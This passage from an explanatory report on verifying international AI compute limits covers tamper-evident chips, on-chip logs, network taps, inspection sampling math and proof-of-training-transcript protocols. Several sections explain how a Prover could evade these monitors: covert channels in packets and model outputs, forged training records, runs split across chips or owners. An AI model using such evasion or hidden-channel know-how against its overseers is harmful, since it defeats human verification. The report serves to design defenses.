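Shavit accepts that a Prover with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, and asks instead whether the Prover can hide the attack. Most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. Tamper-evident packaging makes an attack even harder to hide, because no one can open and restore the packaging without leaving a trace. Ansari also argues for judging protections by whether tampering can be hidden, and compares this standard to the way the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies nuclear agreements.

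Tamper evidence is an easier standard to meet than tamper-proofing, which requires hardware to withstand every attack for as long as the chip is in use. A tamper-evident seal only has to preserve the trace of an attack until an inspector sees it, and inspectors can catch a forbidden run by finding one damaged chip. A covert adversary may therefore decide against an attack it could easily carry out.

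Shavit suggests that the Prover could remove the storage drives from the selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site for inspection. There, the inspector checks for tampering by examining the circuits that enforce signed firmware. Checking the chip's serial number also shows that the Prover hasn't secretly sold it. If inspectors enter the Prover's data centre instead, the Prover's representatives can accompany them throughout, as hosts do in nuclear arms control.

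A seal can also cover a whole server. The AViD report calls for enclosures that prevent physical attacks, or at least detect and record them. At the workshop, Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of the hardware.

Tamper evidence has gaps. Baker and colleagues count switching off secure boot as tampering, but doing so leaves no physical mark, so the chip would have to record the change in protected storage. An attack through a firmware bug might leave no trace. One remedy for such bugs is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified. Adam Chlipala of MIT told the workshop that cheaper formal verification could play a major role in removing them.

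Inspectors would also need to know what an untouched chip looks like, preferably from records made before delivery. Because chips fail for ordinary reasons, a Prover could destroy chips it had tampered with and report them as faulty. From Meta's figures for training its Llama 3 model, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 48 failures a day, though not every failure ruins a chip. An agreement would have to require the Prover to keep broken chips until inspectors had examined them.

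### Signatures that have to last

Secure boot, attestation and signed log entries all fail if someone learns to forge the signatures. A website can replace a weak signature algorithm with a software update, but a chip may have the algorithm and the key for checking firmware fixed in its hardware. Both must then stay secure for as long as the chip writes entries that the Verifier relies on.

If the Prover could forge the chipmaker's signature, it could approve its own firmware without opening a chip. If it could calculate private keys from public ones, it could sign false entries for every chip, and giving each chip its own key would offer no protection. Inspectors would find no damage in either case. Baker and colleagues point out that no one can update firmware in read-only memory, and that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

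If someone finds a new way to forge signatures, the Prover could replace signed entries that only it has stored, but it couldn't change hashes that the Verifier already holds. The Verifier can guard against such replacement by collecting entries early, or by having the Prover regularly commit to the whole log with a single hash and sign that hash with a newer algorithm while the old one is still sound.

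Hashes will probably stay secure longer than many signatures in use today. A large quantum computer could break common signatures, including those based on elliptic curves, but would weaken a hash function such as SHA-256 much less. Post-quantum signatures are designed to withstand quantum computers.

The H100's identity key uses elliptic curves. If someone finds a practical way to break such keys, a rival state may learn of it before the Verifier does. It would therefore be unwise to start a multi-year log on chips that support only these older signatures.

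New firmware could partly upgrade existing chips by creating a post-quantum key for signing the log. The chip's original key could certify the new one while the original is still trustworthy, ideally with an inspector present. ML-DSA, a US standard for post-quantum signatures, produces signatures of 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes, compared with about 100 bytes for elliptic-curve signatures, but the extra size would hardly matter at one snapshot every ten days. The chip would still check its firmware with the old algorithm if that check is fixed in hardware.

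The second version of Caliptra avoids this problem by including post-quantum signatures. Ansari describes another proposal that would repeat it. The design would spread up to 10,000 tiny security blocks across a chip to check usage licences, and they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Each block would have its own elliptic-curve circuit and a public key in permanent memory, so moving to another algorithm would require new chips.

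### Recording outside the AI chip

Baker and colleagues argue that using the same chip for AI work and for checking that work is a handicap. The chipmaker may have to delay or redesign the whole chip to make the record more secure. A separate device can be simpler, and the parties can replace it without discarding the AI chip.

#### A sealed processor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are a family of designs that add a separate "guarantee processor" to the AI chip. In the version Ansari describes, this processor sits inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart write that it could also save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip connects to, and that the enclosure could destroy the chip if it detects tampering. Ansari reports that the designers recommend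 basing the processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra.

The guarantee processor could monitor much of the AI chip's activity, but the long calculations the chip can do between transfers show up only in a memory snapshot. To take a snapshot, the processor has to read the memory through the AI chip, which may block the read, as NVIDIA's chips did in confidential computing mode.

Concentrating security in one processor makes physical protection easier, but it also creates a single point of failure that both sides have to trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree on one simple, open design, scan the finished devices, and take a random sample apart. Ansari notes that no published work has addressed how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through the processor.

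In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In an April 2026 survey, Ansari still classed the approach as needing research and found no working prototype. According to Baker and colleagues, the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip.

#### Hashing traffic at the edge of the data centre

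Cankaya and colleagues record what enters and leaves the data centre, without changing the AI chips. A device on every external connection hashes the contents of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the traffic itself. When the Verifier later picks a hash, the Prover must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work produced it. If the Prover has misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one false record.

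Neither the Prover nor the Verifier has to trust the other's processor, because optical splitters divide the light in a fibre and give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The Prover can confirm that only correct hashes reach the Verifier, and the Verifier can confirm that the Prover's equipment has not altered them. The hashes arrive over a dedicated fibre, so the record also doesn't depend on a signing key inside an AI chip.

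The hardest part is preventing messages hidden in permitted traffic. Every network packet carries some values that the sender can choose freely, such as a port number. A sender that chooses between ports 5000 and 5001 for each connection transmits one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The device therefore overwrites such values with random ones.

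Either party could also hide messages in the random numbers if it chose them alone, so the Prover and the Verifier produce them together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers, and the device uses a combination of the two. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries less information.

Even then, the Prover could hide messages in a model's answers. The Verifier has to accept small deviations when it repeats a calculation because of rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. Faked hardware failures could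 leak about another kilobit per day, far too little for a model but enough for a short message.

The taps work with existing chips, but they don't record what happens between those chips. If a Prover trained a secret model and kept it inside the data centre, the taps would have nothing to record until some result left the building. The design also depends on data having no other way out, such as a hidden radio or signals along the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues specified the device mainly for data centres that answer customers' requests, and haven't yet tested it in hardware.

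Taps can also go inside the data centre. Baker and colleagues propose recording a random sample of the data that racks, servers or individual chips exchange, which would include gradients during training. No one has yet shown how to prove from such a sample that a cluster ran only the declared work. A tap on Blackwell's encrypted links between GPUs would record scrambled data, so the Prover would have to keep the encryption keys and reveal them for a check.

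| Recording point | What it sees | What it misses | Existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | Weights in memory | Everything, if the Prover defeats the firmware | Only chips with the right security features |
| FlexHEG | Traffic to and from the chip, possibly its memory | Work inside the chip between snapshots | Possibly, for one version |
| Taps inside the data centre | Data exchanged between chips or servers | Work that stays within one chip or server | Some versions |
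| Taps at the edge | All network traffic in and out | Training whose results stay inside or leave by a hidden channel | Yes |

Sensors for power or electric current can also work from outside the chip, though they give a much coarser picture.

An agreement could combine recording points so that the Prover has to defeat more than one. If the Prover disabled the chips' firmware and trained a secret model, it would still have to get the weights past the taps to use them elsewhere. But Cankaya and colleagues warn that it could instead run the model inside the data centre and send out only short results, for which even a very slow hidden channel would be enough.

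## How many chips inspectors must examine

Inspectors have to read a chip's log and check the chip for tampering, however well the chip protects the log. A large owner may have hundreds of thousands of chips, so in Shavit's scheme inspectors examine a random sample. The sample must include at least one chip that logged a snapshot during a forbidden run, or one that the Prover altered to prevent such logging. A short calculation gives the required sample size.

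### Deriving the formula

Suppose a Prover owns 100,000 H100 chips, and the rules forbid a certain kind of training run above 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the compute needed to train a 280-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Size limit for a run, in FLOP | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| a | FLOP that one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| C | Chips the Prover owns | 100,000 |
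| T | Length of the run in days | 365 |
| Tₘ | Length of one monitoring period in days | 30 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| p | Chance of detection that the Verifier wants | 0.9 |
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | unknown |

Inspectors draw a new sample in every monitoring period, so that they catch a run at most Tₘ days after it ends.

1. One chip can do aT FLOP over the whole run, so the run needs at least H/(aT) chips, or about 314. The chance that a randomly picked chip is one of them is H/(aTC), about 0.31 percent.
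2. A chip in the run is useful evidence only if it has taken a snapshot. Snapshots come at random moments but at a steady average rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none in Tₘ days is e^(−fTₘ). With three snapshots expected in 30 days, this is 5 percent, which leaves a 95 percent chance of at least one.
3. The chance that a single inspection finds evidence is the product of these two, q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)). In the example, q is about 0.003, or 1 in 335.
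4. Over the whole run, inspectors examine n = sT/Tₘ chips. The chance that every one of these inspections misses is (1 − q)ⁿ.
5. The Verifier wants this chance to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − q) ≤ ln(1 − p). Because ln(1 − q) is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign, so n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

Writing n and q out in full gives the formula:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × Tₘ/T

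The example requires about 771 inspections a year, or 64 every 30 days, which is less than 1 percent of the Prover's chips. (Shavit's appendix ends with the sign the other way round, as an upper limit on the number needed. Inspectors have to treat it as a minimum, as the paper's main text does.)

At that rate, inspectors have about a 17 percent chance of finding the run each month. They are more likely than not to have found it by the end of the fourth month, long before it finishes.

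### Why the guarantee starts at twice the limit

A snapshot is evidence of a violation only if it was taken after the run passed H, because the Prover could have stopped right after any earlier snapshot and stayed within the limit. A run that stops just past H will have produced hardly any such snapshots, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. The 314 chips and 365 days in the example describe the second half of such a run.

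Smaller violations are harder to detect. If the Prover exceeds the limit by 30 percent, the same inspections have only about a 50 percent chance of catching it. The Verifier can compensate by setting the limit at half the size it cares about, but this doubles the number of inspections. Shavit suggests that these smaller violations may not matter much, because a model's error falls slowly as compute increases, so using less than twice the compute may add little capability.

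### What changes the number

Raising the chance of detection from 90 to 99 percent doubles the number of inspections to about 1,540. Deterrence may require far fewer. In Cankaya's example, where any chance of detection above 10 percent is enough to deter, 36 inspections a year would suffice.

If each chip took a snapshot every day instead of every ten days, the number of inspections would fall only from 771 to about 732, because nearly every chip in the run already has a snapshot when they are taken every ten days. With one every hundred days, the formula gives about 2,830 inspections, but this is an overestimate because Shavit counts only the snapshots from one monitoring period, while the hashes accumulate on the chip. One snapshot every ten days therefore looks like a sensible compromise between inspection work and interruptions to training.

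Shavit also assumes that the Prover runs every chip at full speed. At a third of full speed, the run would need three times as many chips, so about 256 inspections a year would be enough.

### From one owner to the whole world

Shavit calculated the annual number of inspections for several past and projected training runs. All figures assume a year-long run, 30-day monitoring periods and a 90 percent chance of detection.

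| Training run | FLOP | Owner with 1,000 chips | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla with 280 billion weights (projected) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla with 1 trillion weights (projected) | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | – | 60 | 6,020 |
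| Chinchilla with 10 trillion weights (projected) | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | – | – | 58 |

A dash means the owner has too few chips to finish the run in a year. For a given size of run, inspectors must examine about the same fraction of the chips whoever owns them. For a run like GPT-3, they must examine almost a quarter of all chips each year, an inspection rate that is hard to imagine worldwide. The fraction falls to 6 chips in 10,000 for a run 400 times larger.

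For a worldwide system, Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

The figure of 1,000 chips per inspector per year is a guess, and it means examining four or five chips every working day. Shavit thinks this is achievable if the Prover brings the chips to a central site, but also recommends practice inspections to estimate the cost better. If an inspector could examine only one chip a day, the system would need about 1,000 inspectors. The IAEA's staff numbers are also an imperfect guide, because the agency doesn't rely on visits alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation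 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that the IAEA increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance as well.

### The calculation with 2026 figures

The world now has more chips than Shavit assumed, and the largest training runs are much bigger. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the number of physical chips at about 20 million too, so the average chip was about as fast as an H100.

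As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the total computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6 times in a year. If the 2025 total grows at that rate through 2026, it will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, the largest training run of known size is the one for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

With Shavit's other settings unchanged, these figures give the following number of inspections a year for the whole world:

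| Limit (H) | 20 million H100-equivalents | 52 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold | 153,000 | 397,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 15,300 | 39,700 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4 | 3,060 | 7,950 |

If each inspector can examine 1,000 chips, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would require 15 inspectors for the 2025 stock and 40 for the larger stock. At a quarter of that speed, it would require 60 and 160, which would still be a small agency.

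Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way, so the 15,300 could be anywhere from 10,000 to 23,000. Epoch compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while Shavit's figure for the H100 is for 16-bit arithmetic. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a Prover that trained in 8 bits would need about half as many chips, and inspectors would have to examine about twice as many.

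The number of chips inspectors must examine also depends on how powerful the chips are. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes for Google, which together have the computing power of 2 million H100s. A Prover that trained on these TPUs would need only 40 percent as many chips as one that used H100s, so a sample that gave every chip in the world an equal chance of selection would be less likely to include one of the Prover's chips. Inspectors can correct for this by making each chip's chance of selection proportional to its computing power.

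How the number of inspections changes over time depends on how the rule sets its compute limit. Under a fixed limit, the number grows with the world's computing power, which is increasing about 2.6-fold a year. Shavit adds that better algorithms will let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a rule about capability would need a falling limit and still more inspections. Under a limit that rises with the largest training runs, the number needed has been falling. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued while the chip stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the number of inspections would roughly halve each year. But Epoch has little data on the size of closed frontier models since early 2025, so outsiders can't be sure the trend has held.

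### Stretching or spreading a run

A Prover might try to avoid being sampled by training on fewer chips for longer. In the example, it could use 157 chips for two years instead of 314 for one. Each inspection would then be half as likely to pick a chip from the run, but there would be twice as many inspections before the run ended, so the overall chance of picking one would barely change.

Shavit checked runs stretched to as much as 100 times their original length, on up to 20 percent of the Prover's chips. When the chance of detection started at 90 percent, stretching always reduced it by less than a twentieth. For a run as small as the one in the example, the chance drops only to 89.96 percent. Stretching also makes the Prover wait longer, while competitors can start later on better chips. Epoch AI has used trends in algorithms, chip prices and training budgets to estimate the longest run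 worth doing.

The opposite plan is to train on many chips for a short time each, in the hope that most of them never take a snapshot. This doesn't work either. The run in the example takes about 114,600 chip-days however the Prover divides them, so it produces about 11,500 snapshots on average. Using more chips spreads these snapshots out:

| Chips in the run | Days on each chip | Chips with at least one snapshot |
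|---|---|---|
| 314 | 365 | 314 |
| 3,819 | 30 | about 3,630 |
| 11,458 | 10 | about 7,240 |

A training run on 314 chips leaves dozens of snapshots on each chip, though inspectors need only one. Spreading the run over 11,458 chips leaves many with none, but over 20 times as many chips carry evidence as in the 314-chip case. Shavit proves that spreading a run over more chips can never lower the chance of detection. It makes no difference whether the chips work at the same time or take turns. The published proof leaves a logarithm out of one derivative, but the result still holds.

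### Owners who share a run

Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared run. Suppose ten owners, each with 100,000 chips, split the run's 314 chips evenly. If the Verifier audits only one owner, its 771 inspections have about a one in five chance of finding the run. Governments might be especially able to arrange this because they can force several companies to take part.

Shavit proposes treating all the owners in the world as one large Prover. In the example, this means 771 inspections for each of the ten owners, which restores the 90 percent chance. Collusion thus forces inspectors to cover every owner, including those no one suspects, but it doesn't raise the fraction of chips they must examine.

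Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The other 29 percent is almost 6 million H100-equivalents, and a system that exempted small owners would leave part of it unexamined. If anyone with fewer than 1,000 chips were exempt, about ten such owners could together complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year with their chips running at a third of full speed. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training would make such exemptions riskier.

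The chips' owners might not know that they are sharing a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, and a customer could rent a modest number of chips from each of several providers. The logging would still work, since every chip takes snapshots wherever it is, but each provider would have to get the training transcript from its customer.

Inspecting every country's chips at the same rate would place most inspections in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Of 15,300 inspections a year, about 11,000 would take place in the United States and 1,500 in China. Even with equal rates, American negotiators might find these totals hard to defend at home.

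### What else has to hold

Inspectors can sample only chips that the Verifier knows about. Shavit proposes that an international group of governments keep a directory linking every chip's serial number to its owner. The group would list each chip at the factory and update its entry whenever someone resells or breaks it. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They expect chips already in use to be harder to trace.

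Inspectors who sample from the directory can discover that a listed chip is missing, but they can't find chips that were never listed. Smuggling despite export controls suggests that many chips could go unlisted. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. At the middle estimate of 660,000, the smuggled chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under a month while running at a third of full speed. Sampling therefore depends on a search for unlisted chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an agreement that would try to locate every cluster of chips above a trivial size.

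Inspectors must also pick each chip independently. Examining whole racks would be easier than examining chips scattered over many buildings, but a training run tends to fill whole racks too. If inspectors used their 771 inspections on about 11 racks of 72 chips, and the forbidden run filled four or five of the Prover's 1,400 racks, the chance of detection would fall from 90 percent to about 3 percent. Inspectors must also be willing to pick the same chip twice, because otherwise the Prover could safely move its run to chips they have already examined.

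Neither side should be able to influence which chips are selected. The Prover would steer inspectors away from its secret run, and a hostile Verifier might steer them towards the servers it most wants to see. Cankaya and colleagues address this for their network device by having both sides commit to random numbers and then combine them, and the same method would work here.

Missing chips are a harder problem. Of the 771 chips that inspectors select in a year, only two or three on average belong to the forbidden run. A Prover that learns which chips were selected could report just those few as broken or lost. Shavit proposes that the Verifier investigate a Prover that loses many chips, but losing three would be enough to hide this run. The Verifier would therefore have to examine broken chips and count any selected chip that is missing as a failed inspection.

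Finally, the calculation assumes that inspectors always notice tampering. If they noticed it only half the time, independently for each chip, they could compensate by inspecting twice as many chips. But a Prover that found a way to disable the log without inspectors noticing would probably use it on every chip in the run, and more inspections wouldn't help. If the available checks can't give enough assurance, the 2025 draft treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices to continually confirm that they stay off.

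## Matching a snapshot to a declared training run

The Verifier can't learn anything about a model from the hashes in a chip's log alone, so the Prover must explain each hash with a training transcript that would produce the logged shard. The Prover must do this for small runs as well as large ones, because the Verifier can't distinguish a shard of a week-long experiment from a shard of a forbidden model without a matching transcript. Nobody has yet found a simpler way to prove that a chip took part only in short runs, and Shavit lists this as a problem worth solving.

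### What a transcript contains

Shavit divides a transcript into three parts, M, D and W:

- M is the settings: the model's design, the optimizer, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), the random seed, and anything else needed to repeat the run.
- D is the training data, in the order and batches in which the model received it.
- W is the series of checkpoints.

Suppose the Prover saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and says that a certain snapshot comes from step 63,400. The Verifier could check the match like this:

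1. It hashes the Prover's saved copy of the shard and confirms that the result is the hash in the log.
2. It loads the checkpoint from step 63,000 and repeats the next 400 steps with the declared data and settings.
3. It compares the shard's part of the resulting model with the saved copy. The two should be very close, though hardware noise will keep them from being identical.

This ties the snapshot to the checkpoint at step 63,000, but the Prover could have made up everything before that. It could even claim that the shard holds only random starting weights, which is Shavit's simplest example of a false transcript.

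Repeating the whole run would be far too expensive as a routine check. A government that did so would have to spend as much on computing as all the AI developers it audits, according to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). Even if the repeat reproduced the shard, a different run might also have produced it.

The Prover also has good reason to keep transcripts secret. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures these transcripts would be among a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

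### Proof of learning

The method of checking a few segments comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which was meant to let a model's real owner prove ownership against someone who had stolen the finished weights. The owner's proof is a record of the training, which a thief should not be able to produce with less computation than the training took.

During training, the owner saves the weights every k steps. It also records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and hashes of those examples. It then encrypts the record so that only the checker can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a date.

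The checker first uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the starting weights in each layer match the distribution that the declared random method would produce. It then measures how far the weights moved from each checkpoint to the next. For every pass through the data, it replays the few segments with the largest moves and accepts the record if each replay ends within a set tolerance of the saved weights. Jia and colleagues expected a forger's shortcuts to show up among the largest moves because honest training tends to change the weights in small steps.

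The experiments used two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 78,000 steps on 50,000 small images. Replaying one step of the ResNet-20 run gave an error of about 0.1 percent of the distance between two independently trained models. Replaying the entire run raised the error to about 95 percent of that distance, so only short replays are informative. The test of the starting weights was sensitive enough that weights failed it after an average of seven training steps for ResNet-20 and one for ResNet-50.

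Jia and colleagues also argued that forgery would take at least as much computation as training. A forger can train forwards, which saves no computation, or work backwards from the stolen weights. Each step back requires finding earlier weights from which a training step leads to the current ones. Checking a single guess takes as much computation as a training step, and the forger must eventually reach weights that look random.

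### How forgers got round it

In 2022, other researchers forged records that passed the check and took less computation than training. A forger can choose the starting weights and the data to suit the desired result. The earlier argument relied on the forger having to follow gradient descent, forwards or backwards, with ordinary data.

Choi and colleagues describe two kinds of attack. A forger has a lot of freedom to pick starting weights that are already close to the stolen model and still pass the statistical test. A forger can also add calculated noise to training examples so that each batch pushes the weights in the desired direction. Reordering genuine examples can have a similar effect. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that fully fixing these weaknesses may depend on a better understanding of optimization.

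Later designs take some of these choices away from the trainer. In *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking outsourced training, the public description of the task fixes the batches before training starts. The trainer must then commit to the ends of all segments before anyone chooses which ones to replay. *SciCheck* draws the segments at random after the commitment, so a forger can't predict which ones need to be genuine. If a tenth of the segments are invented and any invented segment fails its replay, 29 random draws will catch the forgery 95 percent of the time. However, the experiments tested only one way of inventing segments and did not include records designed specifically to survive replays, the kind of forgery that broke proof of learning.

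*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes a protocol that sets the random seed and assumes that trainers cheat only for profit. That assumption is reasonable for the intended users, who earn cryptocurrency by training models, but a state might willingly lose money to hide a weapons programme.

### Proof of training transcript

An arms-control agreement needs a stronger guarantee than proof of learning was designed to give, because the party that might forge a proof is the one that did the real training run.

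| | Proof of learning | Proof of training transcript |
|---|---|---|
| What the check should show | The owner did the work of training | The declared run is the one that produced the snapshot |
| What the forger has | The finished weights, the data and the settings, but not the random choices | The complete true transcript |
| What the forger will spend | Less than the cost of training | Possibly several times the cost of training |

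Shavit defines a protocol for this as a pair of procedures, R and V. R specifies how the Prover must train and what it must report, and the Verifier uses V to accept or reject a transcript. If the Prover submits the true transcript, V must accept it with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small. With δ₁ = 0.01, V would reject fewer than one true transcript in a hundred.

A false transcript is one that differs substantially from the true one in its data or its settings:

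d₁(D, D′) ≥ δ₃ or d₂(M, M′) ≥ δ₄

D and M are the true data and settings, and D′ and M′ are the declared ones. The distance d₁ is the number of examples one must insert or delete to turn one dataset into the other, and d₂ measures the difference in settings. If δ₃ is 10,000, a Prover that leaves 12,000 documents about cyberattacks out of its declared data has submitted a false transcript. If it leaves out 8,000, the definition offers no protection, even if the rule is about those documents.

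The protocol is J-efficient if V needs at most J computing time. It is F-hard if no forger that uses less than F computing time can get a false transcript accepted with probability above 1 − δ₂. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a Verifier might hope for a J of 10²³ FLOP (1 percent of the run) and an F of 10²⁷ FLOP (100 times the run). If F were only as large as the run itself, the Prover could hide a forbidden run by using as much computation again to forge a transcript, and Shavit thinks some adversaries would.

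The paper does not specify how large δ₂ should be. If it were as small as δ₁, a protocol could count as secure even if half of all forgeries passed, because the definition would forbid only forgeries that pass nearly every time. So δ₂ has to be close to 1. Choi and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by requiring the Verifier to reject every false claim with high probability. Their task, proof of training data, is also narrower, because the Verifier has to establish only the data and not the settings.

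### Fixing the start and the order of the data

A transcript can be false even if every step in it replays perfectly. A forger that starts from convenient weights and trains on specially made data has carried out the steps it declares, or could do so on demand. Choi and colleagues therefore require both faithfulness and uniqueness. Faithfulness means that the checkpoints could have come from the declared training, which replays can test. Uniqueness means that the Prover can't find other data that would honestly lead to the same final weights, and ensuring this requires rules about how training may begin.

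Their rule derives the random seed from the data. The Prover hashes every training example, strings the hashes together with a random number r, and hashes the whole string:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the examples, and ∘ joins two strings. Publicly known programs turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the data. By changing the number r, the Prover can repeat an experiment from a different start. A Verifier that has the hashes of the examples can recompute s without seeing the examples.

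If a forger changes one letter in one document, the seed changes, and so do the starting weights and the order of examples. The forger must therefore choose each example before knowing what the weights will be when it is used, and so can't tailor it to push them in a chosen direction. An example that pushed the weights the same way whatever their values would defeat the rule, but Choi and colleagues knew of no way to make one.

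The forger could still try many seeds to find one that leads to the weights it wants. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take impossibly long for most networks. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour. A layer of ten units can be arranged in 3.6 million ways, and a layer of thousands in far more. Training from a random start is equally likely to end in any of these arrangements, so it will almost never end near the one the forger needs.

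The argument has exceptions. A model with a single linear layer ends up with nearly the same weights whatever weights it starts with, so a forger could easily find a suitable seed. The same is true if the data drive all the weights to zero, since rearranging zeros changes nothing. Choi and colleagues leave open exactly which properties a network needs for the argument to hold.

Shavit proposes another way to fix the plan in advance. Before training starts, the chip's firmware logs a hash of the settings and the batches. At that point the Prover can't know which weights the run will pass through or when the chip will take a snapshot, so it can't commit to an innocent plan that will happen to produce the right shard.

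Both methods require the Prover to have its data before training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data as it goes, and neither paper has a solution for this. Choi and colleagues' method can handle data that arrives in portions by computing a new seed for each one, but each portion must be large enough that the forger can't try every possible order. This gap is serious for the agreements Shavit has in mind, since one of the proposed rules would limit reinforcement learning on code.

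Even with the right seed and data, the training program could be rigged. Baker and colleagues give the example of a program that loads finished weights hidden in the training data instead of calculating new ones. They suggest that the Verifier accept only programs with the structure of gradient descent, in which each step adds a simple function of the gradients to the existing weights. The Verifier could cap the length of that function, for instance at 10,000 characters, and calculate the gradients with its own code. That would leave fewer places to hide a trick, though the code that computes the model's output and error would still need close inspection.

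### One large run reported as ten small ones

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP. The Prover trains a model for 100,000 steps, using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then declares ten separate runs of 10,000 steps and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, all below the limit.

An inspector finds a snapshot from step 63,400 of the real run. The Prover declares it as step 3,400 of run 7, whose "starting weights" are really the weights from step 60,000. The data and checkpoints are real, so every segment of run 7 passes a replay.

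Shavit's remedy is to require every run to start from weights that a known program generates from a short seed. The seed must be short because a long enough one could contain the trained weights. The Verifier runs the program with the declared seed for run 7 and compares the result with the first checkpoint. The two don't match, because the checkpoint has already been through 60,000 steps of training.

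This rule alone would also forbid developers from continuing to train an existing model, which they often do. Jia and colleagues allow for this with what they call a chain of trust. A run may start from trained weights if the trainer can point to an earlier record that ends with those weights. That record must either start from a random state or refer to a still earlier record.

The Prover in the example could now declare that run 7 continued run 6, and so on back to run 1. If the agreement counts compute along the whole chain, this would reveal the violation, because the total passes the limit during run 3 and reaches about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the time of the snapshot. If the agreement counts each run separately, the Prover could declare the whole chain and still comply.

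The Verifier also needs to check the links between segments within a run. As *SciCheck* acknowledges, its protocol doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run, so a trainer could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. The Verifier can prevent this with little computation by comparing hashes to check that each segment starts with the weights that ended the one before, and that the last segment ends with the submitted model.

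Long chains cause more false alarms because every record in the chain has to pass. If an honest record passes 99 percent of the time, a chain of ten honest records passes only about 90 percent of the time. A chain may also start from a model the Prover downloaded, whose maker published the weights but no transcript. The Verifier would then need its own estimate of the compute used to train that model. Otherwise, the Prover could train a model in secret, have someone else publish it, and declare it as a download.

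### Whether one shard is enough

The definition of proof of training transcript compares a transcript with the model's full weights, but the Verifier may have only one shard. A forger could try to invent a model that contains this shard and differs from the real one everywhere else. Shavit argues informally that this is about as hard as forging a transcript for the full weights, as long as the shard includes more than one linear layer.

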